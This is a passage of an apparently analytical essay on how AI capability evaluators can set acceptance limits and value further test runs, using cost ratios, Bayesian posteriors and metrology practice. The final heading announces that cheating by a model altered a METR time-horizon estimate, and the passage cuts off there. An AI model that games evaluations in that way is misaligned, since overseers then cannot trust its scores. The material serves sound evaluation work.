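| ISO 14253-1, current edition | 5% | 19 to 1 against a false acceptance |
| ISO 14253-1, older edition | 2.3% | about 43 to 1 against a false acceptance |
| "3 sigma" rule in ILAC's list | 0.16% | about 620 to 1 against a false acceptance |
| "6 sigma" rule in ILAC's list | under one in a million | over 999,999 to 1 against a false acceptance |
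| Anti-doping decision limit | 5% | 19 to 1 against wrongly accusing an athlete |
| Speeding tickets in OIML's example | 0.1% | 999 to 1 against wrongly fining a driver |

These ratios are poor evidence of what anyone believes the errors cost. When ISO moved from two standard uncertainties to 95%, the implied ratio fell by more than half. ISO's stated reason was that the new rule keeps the risk constant however wide the specification is compared with the measurement uncertainty, not that bad parts had become less costly.

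The implied ratio is much higher for a speeding ticket than for a doping finding, even though a wrongful ticket usually costs a driver a fine and a wrongful doping finding can end an athlete's career. OIML explains that the standard for tickets is strict because a driver may contest one in court, so the police need to be confident that the offence happened.

Part of the gap arises because the anti-doping rule, as ILAC describes it, gives every laboratory the same guard band, 1.645 times the largest standard uncertainty that the World Anti-Doping Agency accepts. For a laboratory with half that uncertainty, the guard band is 3.29 times its own standard uncertainty, which implies a ratio of about 2,000. An AI evaluator who publishes a fixed pass mark and later adds runs will raise her implied ratio in the same way, perhaps without noticing.

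A developer that uses the 95% rule still has to show that a ratio of 19 is reasonable for its model. Calculating the ratio is useful because people can argue about whether one error is 19 times as bad as the other more easily than they can argue about a confidence level.

### Harm that nobody can price

Some people would reject assigning numerical losses to errors when the harm is a catastrophe. They would argue that mass death can't be quantified, and that if the evaluator used any number large enough to reflect its gravity, they would have to restrict every model.

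The second part of this objection is weaker than it looks if the posterior is reliable. With a uniform prior, 100 runs and fixed losses with λ at one million, the evaluator can still clear a model that succeeds in 26 runs or fewer. If the model fails every run, the calculated probability that θ is at least 0.50 is about 4 × 10⁻³¹, low enough to clear the model at any ratio anyone is likely to propose.

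However, she should not believe a probability that small, because it is right only if the test captured the ability that matters. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the model is above the threshold and the tasks failed to reveal it. Then the probability p cannot fall below about 0.001, whatever the score and however many times the test is run, and she will restrict every model if the ratio is above 999. This is the strongest version of the objection, and it does not require an infinite loss.

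One reply is that the evaluator rarely needs to know the exact value of λ. She can calculate the ratio at which her verdict would change, (1 − p)/p, and judge whether λ is higher or lower. In the running example, with fixed losses, this ratio is about 5. If the threshold concerns weapons capable of mass casualties, most people would agree that a false clearance is more than 5 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, so she can restrict the model without assigning a monetary value to deaths.

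The reply works less well for lower scores. If she believes only that λ is between 9 and 99, she can clear a model with 38 successes or fewer and restrict one with 44 or more, but from 39 to 43 the verdict depends on the exact value of λ. For catastrophic harm the plausible range may cover several powers of ten, which widens the band of undecided scores. At p = 0.001, she would have to decide whether a false clearance is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and few people have a firm view on that.

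Another reply is that the loss from a false clearance includes only the harm that the full safeguards would have prevented. A catastrophe may be almost unimaginably bad, but a false clearance only increases its probability. In an invented example, a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a catastrophe as one million. For a model above the threshold, the probability of catastrophe is 3 in 100,000 under weaker safeguards and 2 in 100,000 under the full ones. Clearing the model therefore adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability, which is 10 units of expected loss. It also avoids the burden of the full safeguards, which is 1 unit, so the net loss from a false clearance is 9 units.

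The loss should include only harm that restricting the model could prevent, not harm that would happen anyway. Counting this way turns an apparently unlimited loss into a modest ratio, but the evaluator must then estimate a tiny difference between two small probabilities. If the true difference is ten times the estimate, the ratio is 99, although with fixed losses an error of that size changes the acceptance limit only modestly.

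The less harm the safeguards prevent, the lower the ratio and the easier it is to clear a dangerous model. If even the full safeguards barely help, the developer should consider whether to release the model at all, but the calculation only compares clearing the model with restricting it. Schuett and colleagues call thresholds "red lines" when they mark capabilities as unacceptable regardless of mitigations. For these thresholds, the developer needs to compare releasing the model with withholding it.

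Neither reply answers someone who thinks that avoiding delay, however long, never justifies any added probability of catastrophe. On that view λ is infinite, and the evaluator should restrict every model unless she is certain it is below the threshold. Few people apply such a standard to other technologies, but it is mathematically consistent.

### Rules that avoid a single probability

Decision theorists have proposed rules for people who distrust either the estimated losses or the probabilities. The minimax loss rule picks the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. Minimax regret measures how far each action falls short of the best one available in the same situation, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Here are both rules applied to the invented catastrophe, leaving out harm that would happen under either verdict.

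| Verdict | Loss if θ is below T | Loss if θ is at or above T | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Restrict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both rules require the evaluator to restrict the model after a test, whatever the score, because neither uses the probability that the model is above the threshold. Minimax loss therefore produces the outcome that the objectors warned about.

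Minimax regret is more useful for choosing an acceptance limit before the test. For each possible limit, the evaluator averages the regret over the scores a model with a given θ might produce, then finds the θ with the highest average. Among models that need the full safeguards, the worst case is a model exactly at T, where the regret is 9 times the chance of clearing it. Among the rest, the worst case is a model just below T, where the regret equals the chance of restricting it. Raising the limit increases the first regret and reduces the second, so the best limit is the one that makes them equal. At that limit, the chance of clearing a model at T is 0.10, which gives the same guard band of 1.28 standard errors as the expected-loss rule with fixed losses.

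The calculation does not use a prior, which should reassure anyone who dislikes them. It still needs the figure of 9, so it doesn't help someone who cannot put a number on the harm. Minimax loss leads to restricting every model, even when applied in advance, because any chance of clearing a model above T increases the worst-case loss.

A less drastic option is to use a set of probabilities instead of one. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, uses the term "credal set" for all the probability distributions that the evidence leaves open. Under one decision rule, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), the decision-maker finds each action's worst expected result across the set and chooses the action for which that result is best.

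The running example has three candidate priors. After 45 successes, they give probabilities of 0.06, 0.16 and 0.43 that the model is at or above the threshold. With fixed losses and λ = 9, the worst expected loss is 9 × 0.43 = 3.87 for clearing and 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 for restricting, so the evaluator restricts the model. A lower score could still lead her to clear it. If the probabilities ran from 0.02 to 0.08, the worst expected losses would be 0.72 for clearing and 0.98 for restricting. Unlike minimax loss, the rule therefore responds to evidence. But if she includes every conceivable probability in the set, she again restricts everything. Iskandar warns that the rule can be conservative when the set is broad or contains extreme members.

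Iskandar's main result concerns the value of information to someone who decides this way. His example has two possible states and two actions, each of which gains 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other. Under any single probability, learning the state before choosing is worth at most 1. If every probability is admissible, both actions have a worst expected result of −1, while knowing the state guarantees +1, so the information is worth 2. A cautious evaluator may therefore value testing more than anyone who holds a single prior from her set. The difference disappears if she can choose between the actions by tossing a coin. Iskandar also argues that the analyst should fix the decision rule before seeing results, because the value of a study depends on the rule.

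The evaluator can derive the set from the data instead of building it from a handful of priors. Martin, Prim and Williams (2026) do this in *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models*, then choose the action with the smallest upper expected loss, which is the highest expected loss that the set allows. They object to ordinary Bayesian posteriors, including those from default priors, because they tend to give high probability to some false hypotheses.

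In the running example, their upper probability that θ is at least 0.50 equals the chance that a model exactly at the threshold would score at least 5 successes away from 50, in either direction. That chance is 0.37, well above the Bayesian probability of 0.16. With fixed losses and λ = 9, their method clears a model with 41 successes or fewer, compared with 43 under the uniform prior. Lowering the cutoff by two successes seems a fair trade for removing an assumption that a developer could otherwise exploit, but someone still has to choose the cost ratio.

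### Who should choose the ratio

In metrology, OIML calls the probability of a false acceptance the consumer's risk, because the consumer often bears the loss, and the probability of a false rejection the producer's risk, because the producer cannot sell an item that failed. Under ILAC's guidance, the recipient of a laboratory's verdict specifies the decision rule and takes the associated risk.

AI developers generally write their own rules, while much of the risk from a false clearance falls on people who never see the evaluation. Suppose that λ is 9 for society as a whole, but the developer bears a third of the harm from a false clearance and all of the loss from a false alarm. Its private ratio is then 3. With fixed losses, its break-even probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25 and its acceptance limit rises to about 0.466, so it clears the model with 45 successes. Even if everyone at the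 company is honest, a model exactly at the threshold would have about a 25% chance of being cleared, compared with 10% at the ratio of 9.

Users also lose from a false alarm, so the developer may not bear all of that loss either. If it bears half, its private ratio is 6, and it restricts the model after all. The private ratio is too low whenever the developer bears a smaller share of the harm than of the loss from delay. Liability law and concern for its reputation can bring these shares closer together, but if the harm exceeds the company's entire value, others will always bear part of it.

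The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, with an average score of 1.54 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds averaged −1.43, the lowest score of all 98 statements. Respondents also leaned against governments alone setting them, at −0.42, and generally favoured involving several groups. The survey collected opinions about thresholds and did not measure how far conflicts of interest have changed actual verdicts. The same concern applies to the cost ratio, because it determines how close to a threshold a developer may go.

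Whoever chooses the ratio should fix it before the test, for the same reason that the prior should be fixed then. ILAC points out that the same measurement can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one, so it expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule beforehand. Once the evaluator in the running example has seen 45 successes, a developer who wants a clearance only has to argue that λ is 5 instead of 9, or keep λ at 9 and argue that losses grow with the distance from the threshold. Outsiders would have no way to tell whether either argument was sincere.

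If the developer publishes the ratio and the shape of the loss in advance, it has to defend them without knowing which verdict they will produce. It can still choose too low a ratio, but critics can then challenge it before the model's release depends on it.

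## What more evaluation runs are worth

With 45 successes in 100 runs and a cost ratio of 9, the evaluator should restrict the model if she has to decide now. But the model is probably below the threshold, so a restriction would probably be a false alarm, and more runs might let her clear the model. Before she starts them, she can calculate how much they are likely to reduce her loss and compare that with the money and time they would take.

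The method comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which separates choosing an action once the results are in (terminal analysis) from choosing which experiment to run (preposterior analysis). To value an experiment, the analyst finds the best action after each possible result and averages the outcomes, weighting each result by its probability. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is the other classic source.

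### Perfect information, sample information and net value

Suppose the evaluator could learn θ exactly before deciding. She would then make no errors and suffer no loss. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore the whole expected loss of the better verdict open to her now. With fixed losses, in units of one false alarm:

EVPI = the smaller of pλ and 1 − p.

After 45 successes in 100, restricting has the smaller expected loss, 0.84. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore also 0.84, which is the most that a test of any size can be worth.

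A real test leaves some uncertainty. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected loss that a stated number of further runs, m, would save:

EVSI(m) = expected loss of the best verdict now − average expected loss of the best verdict after m further runs.

The net value is EVSI(m) minus the cost of the m runs. The best sample size is the one with the highest net value. If the net value is negative for every m, she should decide on the evidence she has.

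This subtraction requires the loss from a run and the loss from an error to be in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that the unit need not be money. A clinic director testing a new drug might measure both in patients cured, since the trial may also help or harm the patients in it. The evaluator can ask how many runs she would be willing to make to be sure of avoiding one false alarm. If the answer is 1,000, the loss from each run is 0.001 of the loss from a false alarm.

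Information has value for a decision only if some possible result would change the action. In an example from *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025), an engineer has to choose between three protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The more expensive ones are stronger, and on present knowledge the middle one has the lowest total of cost and expected damage. The strength of each system is uncertain, with the same standard deviation for all three. Learning the exact strength of the cheapest system is worth €459,000, because it may turn out strong enough to buy. Learning the strength of the middle system is worth €81,000, and learning that of the strongest is worth nothing, because no finding about its strength would change the choice.

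Straub and colleagues also warn against counting information that nobody can obtain. Perfect information would be worth €2.3 million if it included the largest load the system would ever face, but future loads are random and no study can reveal them. Without that knowledge, the figure is €0.92 million. Likewise, the evaluator's EVPI of 0.84 is the value of learning θ, which testing can estimate. It excludes the value of knowing whether anybody will actually misuse the model.

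### One more attempt after three successes in ten

An evaluator can do the whole calculation by hand if the test is small enough. A result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, is suitable. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours, and it gave the model up to 100 million tokens (word fragments the model reads and writes) per attempt.

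AISI did not set a pass mark for this test, so suppose for illustration that the threshold is a success rate of 0.50, that λ is 9 with fixed losses, and that the evaluator starts from a uniform prior. After 3 successes and 7 failures, her posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 4 and 8, and the probability that θ is at least 0.50 is 232/2,048, or 0.113. Her expected loss is 1.02 if she clears the model and 0.887 if she restricts it, so she restricts it, but the difference is small.

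Now she considers an eleventh attempt. Her probability that it succeeds is the mean of the posterior, 4/12.

| Eleventh attempt | Probability | Probability of being at or above T afterwards | Best verdict | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2/3 | 0.073 | Clear | 0.657 |
| Success | 1/3 | 0.194 | Restrict | 0.806 |

The average expected loss after the attempt is 2/3 × 0.657 + 1/3 × 0.806 = 0.707. The attempt therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.887 − 0.707 = 0.18 of the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs the developer $1 million, she should be willing to pay up to $180,000 for the attempt.

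On average the attempt will leave the probability unchanged, since 2/3 × 0.073 + 1/3 × 0.194 = 0.113. All the value comes from the case where the model fails, because a success only confirms the verdict she already had. After a failure, restricting the model would have an expected loss of 0.927, and she can switch to clearing it, which has an expected loss of 0.657.

The value of another attempt also depends on the cost ratio, λ. A single attempt can change the verdict only if λ is between about 4.2 and 12.7, which corresponds to a break-even probability between 0.073 and 0.194. At λ = 19, even a failure would leave the probability above the break-even value of 0.05, so a single further attempt would be worth nothing.

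At λ = 9, two further attempts are worth 0.25 and ten are worth 0.47, a little over half of the EVPI of 0.887. The second attempt adds much less than the first. The evaluator has about a 73% chance of being able to clear the model after ten more attempts.

But such a clearance might not have stayed valid for long. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) had completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Under the invented threshold, that result gives a 0.73 probability that the newer version is at or above T. Chance could explain part of the difference, since two equally capable versions would show a gain at least this large about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, which makes a real improvement more likely. Further runs on the old version are worth doing only if the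 verdict will apply to that version for long enough to matter.

### Choosing the number of runs

With 45 successes in 100 runs, one more run is worth exactly nothing. Even if it fails, the probability of being at or above T only falls from 0.16 to about 0.14, which is still too high to clear the model. Two or three more runs are also worth nothing, because the probability would still be too high if they all failed. Four failures in a row would lower it to about 0.086, enough for her to clear the model, but she has less than a 10% chance of seeing that result, so four more runs are worth only about 0.01.

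Larger batches of runs are worth much more. The figures below are based on the Beta posterior, with normal approximations, and an assumed loss per run of 0.001 times the loss from a false alarm.

| Further runs | Chance that she can then clear the model | EVSI | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
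| 400 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

If the evaluator can choose only between 25, 100 and 400 runs, she should make 100. If she can choose any number, 150 to 200 would be slightly better. The net value hardly changes over that range, so she does not need to find the exact optimum.

Without further runs, she restricts the model, with an 84% chance of a false alarm and no chance of a false clearance. With 100 more runs, she would clear it if no more than 45 succeeded. The chance of a false alarm would fall to about 33%, and the chance of a false clearance would rise to about 1.5%. At nine units each, false clearances would add about 0.14 to the expected loss, while fewer false alarms would reduce it by about 0.51. The net reduction of 0.37 is the EVSI.

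EVPI limits how large a test the evaluator needs to consider. If each run adds 0.001 to the loss, 840 runs would add as much as perfect information is expected to remove, so the evaluator can ignore any larger test. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend using the expected loss in this way because it reduces the work of finding the best sample size.

Whether to run more tests, and how many, depends heavily on the price per run. At 0.01 per run, no number of further runs is worth its cost, and she should restrict the model on the present evidence. At 0.0001, 1,000 runs (worth about 0.68) are a better choice than 400. The price should include the computing bill and the cost of any delay to the release during testing. A delay that is the same for any batch size is a fixed cost, which doesn't affect which batch size is best but can make testing not worthwhile.

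All these figures are for a batch of runs that she commits to in advance. If she can see results as they arrive and stop early, the same maximum number of runs is worth at least as much.

### Where further runs are worth most

When one error is worse than the other, further testing is most useful at a score away from the threshold, even though the evaluator is least sure which side the model is on when the score is right at it. The table shows what 100 further runs are worth after different results from the first 100, again with λ = 9.

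| Successes in the first 100 runs | Probability of being at or above T | Verdict now | EVPI | EVSI of 100 further runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | under one in a billion | Clear | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 35 | 0.001 | Clear | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.02 | Clear | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 43 | 0.08 | Clear | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 44 | 0.12 | Restrict | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 45 | 0.16 | Restrict | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.50 | Restrict | 0.50 | 0.05 |
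| 55 | 0.84 | Restrict | 0.16 | under 0.01 |

Further runs are worth most after 43 or 44 successes, on either side of the acceptance limit of 0.436. The two verdicts then have nearly equal expected losses, so a small change in the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is enough to reverse the decision. After 50 successes, the model is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, but restricting it has an expected loss of 0.50, against 4.5 for clearing it. That verdict would change only if at most 40 of the next 100 runs succeeded, so further runs are worth about a tenth as much as they are after 44 successes.

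At 20 successes, the EVPI is about three billionths of the loss from a false alarm. If the evaluator is concerned only about chance error, she has no reason to do another run. Her remaining doubts will be about whether the tasks and testing method brought out what the model can do, and more runs of the same kind cannot settle those.

For a developer with several models to test and a limited budget, this means giving extra runs to the models whose scores are near the acceptance limit. If both kinds of error cause equal loss, that limit is the threshold T, so extra runs are most valuable there.

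The location and size of the peak also depend on the shape of the loss. If both losses grow at the same rate with distance from T, the EVPI has a simple formula under a normal distribution, which the health-economics blog Healthcare Economist gives for choosing between treatments. In the notation used here it is:

EVPI = a × SE × L(d),

where a is the slope of the loss, d is the distance between the score and the threshold in standard errors, and L is the unit normal loss function. If the score is on the far side of the threshold, d is counted as positive too. The formula shows that perfect information is worth more when the estimate is imprecise, when mistakes are expensive and when the score is close to the threshold.

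The first part of the formula also applies to the mixed case from the discussion of error losses, where a false alarm always carries a loss of 1 and a false clearance carries a loss of 9 for every 0.10 by which θ exceeds T. With 45 successes in 100, the evaluator clears the model in that case, so the EVPI is the expected loss of clearing it, 90 × 0.05 × L(1), or about 0.37, compared with 0.84 under fixed losses. Perfect information is worth less here because the most likely mistake, clearing a model slightly above the threshold, now does little harm.

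Changing the prior affects the EVPI less than it affects the verdict. The three priors considered earlier gave probabilities of 0.06, 0.16 and 0.43 after 45 successes, and the corresponding EVPIs are about 0.53, 0.84 and 0.57. People who disagree about the verdict could therefore still agree that a cheap and informative test is worth running.

### Calculating the value by simulation

The Beta distribution makes the example easy, but many evaluations have tasks of different difficulty, several scores or losses with an unusual shape. Simulation works for all of them, provided that the evaluator can describe how test results depend on the model's true ability. To find the value of m further runs:

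1. Calculate the expected loss of each verdict from the current posterior, and note the smaller one.
2. Draw a possible value of θ at random from the current posterior.
3. Simulate m further runs of a model with that θ, and count the successes.
4. Update the posterior with the simulated result, calculate the expected loss of each verdict, and record the smaller one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and average the recorded losses.
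6. Subtract that average from the loss noted in step 1. The difference is the EVSI.
7. Subtract the cost of m runs to get the net value, then repeat the whole procedure for other values of m.

In step 4, the evaluator must choose the verdict from the simulated score alone. If she uses the θ drawn in step 2, which she would never see in a real test, she will always choose correctly and calculate the EVPI instead.

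In the running example, 10,000 repetitions give an estimate with a standard error of at most about 0.005. This is precise enough to distinguish the results for 100 runs from those for 25, but perhaps not those for 150 from those for 200.

Step 4 can be slow when there is no formula for the posterior, because each repetition then needs a separate Bayesian calculation. Straub and colleagues describe a shortcut that avoids these calculations, taken from work by Strong and others in medical decision-making. The analyst simulates many pairs of a true state and a test result, calculates the loss of every action in each pair, and fits a smooth curve for each action that predicts its loss from the test result. They prefer to use the curves only to pick an action for each simulated test result, and then to average the losses already calculated for the chosen actions, so an error in a curve matters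 only if it leads to the wrong choice.

They tested the idea on the uncertain average load in their protection example. The value of load measurements rose with the number of measurements and levelled off towards €336,000, the value of knowing that average exactly. The evaluator should see the same pattern in her own results. An EVSI that exceeds the EVPI by more than simulation error suggests a mistake in the code.

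### Paying for a better measurement

Metrologists face the same choice when they decide how precise an instrument to buy. In an example from OIML's guide, a product is accepted whenever its measured value is between an upper and a lower limit. The production process is centred between the limits, which are each three standard deviations from its mean. The guide compares an instrument whose standard uncertainty is one eighth of the distance between the limits with one whose uncertainty is a fifth as large.

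| Instrument | Bad items accepted, per 1,000 made | Good items rejected, per 1,000 made |
|---|---|---|
| Less precise | about 1 | about 15 |
| Five times as precise | about 0.4 | about 0.7 |

OIML says that whether the improvement is worth buying depends on its cost and on the money saved through fewer wrong decisions, but it gives no figures for either. If accepting a bad item costs 9 times as much as rejecting a good one, the better instrument cuts the losses per 1,000 items from 24 to about 4.3 times the cost of a false rejection. It is then worth up to about 2% of that cost per item. The upgrade would probably save less if the manufacturer also chose the best acceptance limits for each instrument, because some of the losses with the less precise one come from limits that ignore the cost ratio.

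An AI evaluator who wanted a standard error five times smaller would need 25 times as many runs. She would have to pay for those runs again with each new model, whereas the factory buys its instrument once and uses it on every item.

Pendrill's method, called optimised uncertainty, finds the precision that minimises the combined cost of testing and wrong decisions. Extra testing is worthwhile until it costs more than it saves by reducing wrong decisions. This is the same as choosing the sample size with the highest net value, since both methods add the cost of the test to the cost of the remaining errors. Pendrill applied the method to the gaps around car body panels, where the cost of a wrong decision included customer dissatisfaction, and had earlier used it to decide how often to recalibrate instruments.

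King and Nayak trace the approach to a 1996 paper by Thompson and Fearn. Their own model gives an idea of how much a small gain in precision can be worth. In it, a firm that loses access to accurate calibration has an additional error up to a quarter as large as its existing measurement uncertainty. Independent errors combine by their squares, so the total rises by only about 3%. In their example, the chance of rejecting a good item rises from 5% to 5.3%, the chance of passing a defective one rises from 20% to 21.4%, and the cost of mistakes rises by 0.8% of the value of output. The starting error rates are conventional figures, not measurements from a real factory. An AI evaluator could reduce her standard error by about 3% with about 6% more runs, which would be cheap for most tests.

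### Better measurement in the choice of models

*Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies what better measurement of AI is worth in an ordinary business decision. A company has to choose one language model for each kind of work, such as coding or customer support, within a fixed budget. It knows the prices and the amount of work but not how well each model does each kind. Its records can be misleading because a model may have received easier requests than the others, or because the recorded score is a poor proxy for what the company wants.

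Khosravi and Huo ask whether the best assignment of models is the same for every set of quality figures consistent with the evidence. If it is, they call the decision settled, and the company has no reason to measure further, however uncertain the figures are. They show that two calculations are enough to check this when the budget is fixed. The analyst first finds the best assignment using the current estimates. She then lowers the quality of every chosen model and raises that of every alternative as far as the evidence allows, and solves the problem again. If the first assignment is still optimal, the decision is settled. If not, the differences between the two assignments show which measurements could still matter.

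To estimate the value of better information, they replayed existing benchmark results, where every model's quality on every prompt is already known. On the LLMRouterBench benchmark, they compared three assignments under a budget of eight times the minimum possible cost.

| Information used to assign the models | Average quality | Spending per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Company records alone | 0.480 | $3,109 |
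| Records corrected with some randomised tests | 0.492 | $3,850 |
| True quality figures | 0.526 | $4,386 |

Perfect information about average quality therefore improved quality by about 0.046 per request, and the corrected records achieved roughly a quarter of that gain. The company spent 41% more with the true figures than with its records alone, though it stayed within its budget of $4,557. The gain is free only if money left in the budget has no other use. These are realised gains across repeated replays, whereas EVPI and EVSI are expectations that a decision-maker calculates before seeing the results.

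On 150 paid software tasks, assigning models with the available quality figures earned about $1,000 more than using the best single model for every task. Knowing in advance how each model would do on each task would have added another $35,000. Khosravi and Huo treat this $35,000 as an upper bound, because the perfect assignment is made task by task, while the realistic one is made by groups of tasks. No affordable test could predict every individual outcome, so most of the $35,000 may be unobtainable, like advance knowledge of the largest load in the engineering example.

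In separate results on the same benchmark, testing 35% of the combinations of model and work removed 32% of the loss from trusting the records. This was 89% of the reduction that unlimited testing of the same kind would have achieved. As with the evaluator's batches of runs, most of the benefit came well before the measurement was complete.

Better information can also make a decision worse if the decision-maker misunderstands what it measures. In theory EVSI is never negative, because a person whose probabilities correctly describe the test can always ignore the result. Khosravi and Huo found that this condition failed in the logs of a service that recorded both clicks and likes. They treated clicks as the recorded score and likes as the outcome that mattered. Trusting the log lost 1.76 likes per 1,000 requests compared with the best assignment. Partly correcting for unequal requests lost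 1.57, a difference small enough to be chance, but removing their effect completely raised the loss to 2.01. The log had favoured some models and the clicks had favoured others, so the two errors had partly cancelled until one was corrected without the other.

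## Uncertainty that repeated runs cannot remove

The value of 0.37 for 100 further runs rests on the assumption that the evaluator would learn θ with enough runs, which would be true if chance were the only source of error in her scores. But she may also have picked tasks that are unusually easy or hard for this model, or made a mistake that affected every run. For example, she may have written a poor prompt, stopped each run too early, or failed some attempts that another evaluator would have passed. Repeating the runs does not average out a shared error, which is an error common to all of them.

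θ must therefore be defined under the conditions the threshold is about, including good prompting and enough computing power. Unlimited runs of a flawed test would give a very precise estimate of something other than the capability the threshold concerns.

### Repeating tasks and adding tasks

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much of a score's uncertainty comes from chance between runs and how much from the choice of tasks. They gave 16 language models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. For a score averaged over N tasks with R runs each, they use the formula

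variance of the score = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N,

where σ_b² is the variance of the model's success rate from one task to the next, and μ_w is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs per task shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both.

For the typical model, differences between tasks made up about three quarters of the variance of a single run. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed that model's confidence interval by only 14%, and by at most 23% for any model. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so repeating them added little information.

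Suppose the evaluator's 100 runs had been five runs on each of 20 tasks. If three-quarters of the variance still came from differences between tasks, her standard error would be about 0.099 instead of 0.050. More runs on the same 20 tasks could never lower it below 0.096. The 0.050 in the running example assumes that each of the 100 runs uses a different task.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, show a similar pattern in some tests. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It passed 42 every time, failed six every time and passed the other two in four runs out of five. Results varied more in *AgentLens* (2026), where GLM-5.1, chosen because it was mid-range, had mixed results over five runs on 16 of 32 coding scenarios. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the independent evaluator METR, reports that on tasks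 close to the limit of GPT-5's ability, the model always passed about a third, always failed a third and had mixed results on the rest.

New tasks are usually more expensive than new runs, because somebody has to write and check them. If a task costs c_p to create and each run costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise use of a fixed budget is

R = √( μ_w c_p / (σ_b² c_g) )

runs per task. On their data, a task that costs as much as 25 runs justifies two or three runs, and a task that costs as much as 88 runs justifies five. They tested only short programs at one low setting for randomness, so an evaluator of long agent tasks should estimate the ratio from a small pilot of her own.

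If a developer defined the threshold as a success rate on one specific list of tasks, the choice of tasks would no longer be a source of error. But the threshold would then cover only those tasks, and a model below the threshold could still be dangerous at others.

### The floor under the guard band

Suppose the shared error has standard deviation τ (tau), is equally likely to raise or lower the score, and is independent of the chance error. The total standard deviation is then √(SE² + τ²). If τ = 0.05, λ = 9 and every run uses a new task, the guard band and acceptance limit are as follows.

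| Runs | Standard error | Guard band without shared error | Guard band with shared error | Acceptance limit with shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.091 | 0.409 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.428 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0.436 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.436 |

With this shared error, the guard band for 10,000 runs is as wide as it would be for 100 runs without the error. The evaluator who measured a score of 0.45 over 400 runs would previously have cleared the model, but now she has to restrict it.

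Ignoring shared error also makes further runs look more valuable than they are. When shared error is included, the probability that the model is at or above the threshold after 45 successes in 100 runs rises from 0.16 to about 0.24, and restricting it has an expected loss of 0.76. Another 100 runs on new tasks would reduce that loss by about 0.08, compared with the EVSI of 0.37 calculated earlier. At 0.001 per run, they would cost 0.10, so she should not do them. None of the other batch sizes considered earlier is worth its cost either.

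The evaluator cannot estimate τ by looking at the spread of her own runs. She has to change the conditions and see how far the score moves. METR (2026) did this in January when it replaced the software that runs its evaluations. On the same tasks, METR's estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and it found that o3 and GPT-4o had scored significantly higher on the old system. (The estimates are time horizons, explained below.)

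Poor prompting and early cut-offs nearly always lower a score, so their average effect is not zero. If the evaluator expects them to reduce the score by 0.03, she should lower the acceptance limit by the same amount, from 0.409 to 0.379 with 100 runs.

### Comparing different kinds of further work

To decide what to work on next, the evaluator can calculate the value of partial perfect information, which is how much her expected loss would fall if she learned one uncertain quantity exactly while the others stayed uncertain. In the engineering example, this value was €459,000 for the exact strength of the cheapest protection system.

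Suppose that her tasks are meant to take a human expert about a day, and that the shared error of 0.05 has two parts. One comes from elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do, and has a standard deviation of 0.04. The other has a standard deviation of 0.03 and comes from misjudging how long the tasks take people, which makes the test easier or harder than she intended. (The squares of 0.04 and 0.03 add up to the square of 0.05.) She can reduce it with human baselines, which are timed attempts by people. After 45 successes on 100 different tasks, with λ = 9 and the split between runs and tasks from Zhou and colleagues, the values are:

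| Further work, if she could do it perfectly | Standard deviation of the error removed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same 100 tasks | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| Run new tasks | 0.050 | 0.24 |
| Improve prompting, tools and compute budget | 0.040 | 0.13 |
| Collect human baselines | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| All of these | 0.071 | 0.76 |

Like the EVPI, each value is an upper limit before costs. Repeating the same tasks is worth almost nothing here, even if it is nearly free. The separate values add up to much less than 0.76 because removing one error leaves the others, so the guard band stays wide. Combining new tasks with better elicitation can therefore be worthwhile when neither would be on its own.

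The ranking changes as evidence accumulates. If the model had scored 0.45 on 400 different tasks, unlimited new tasks would be worth only about 0.11. Learning the whole shared error would be worth about 0.55, up from 0.24 after 100 tasks.

### How cheating changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task. METR runs the model on 228 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates success rate to task length.

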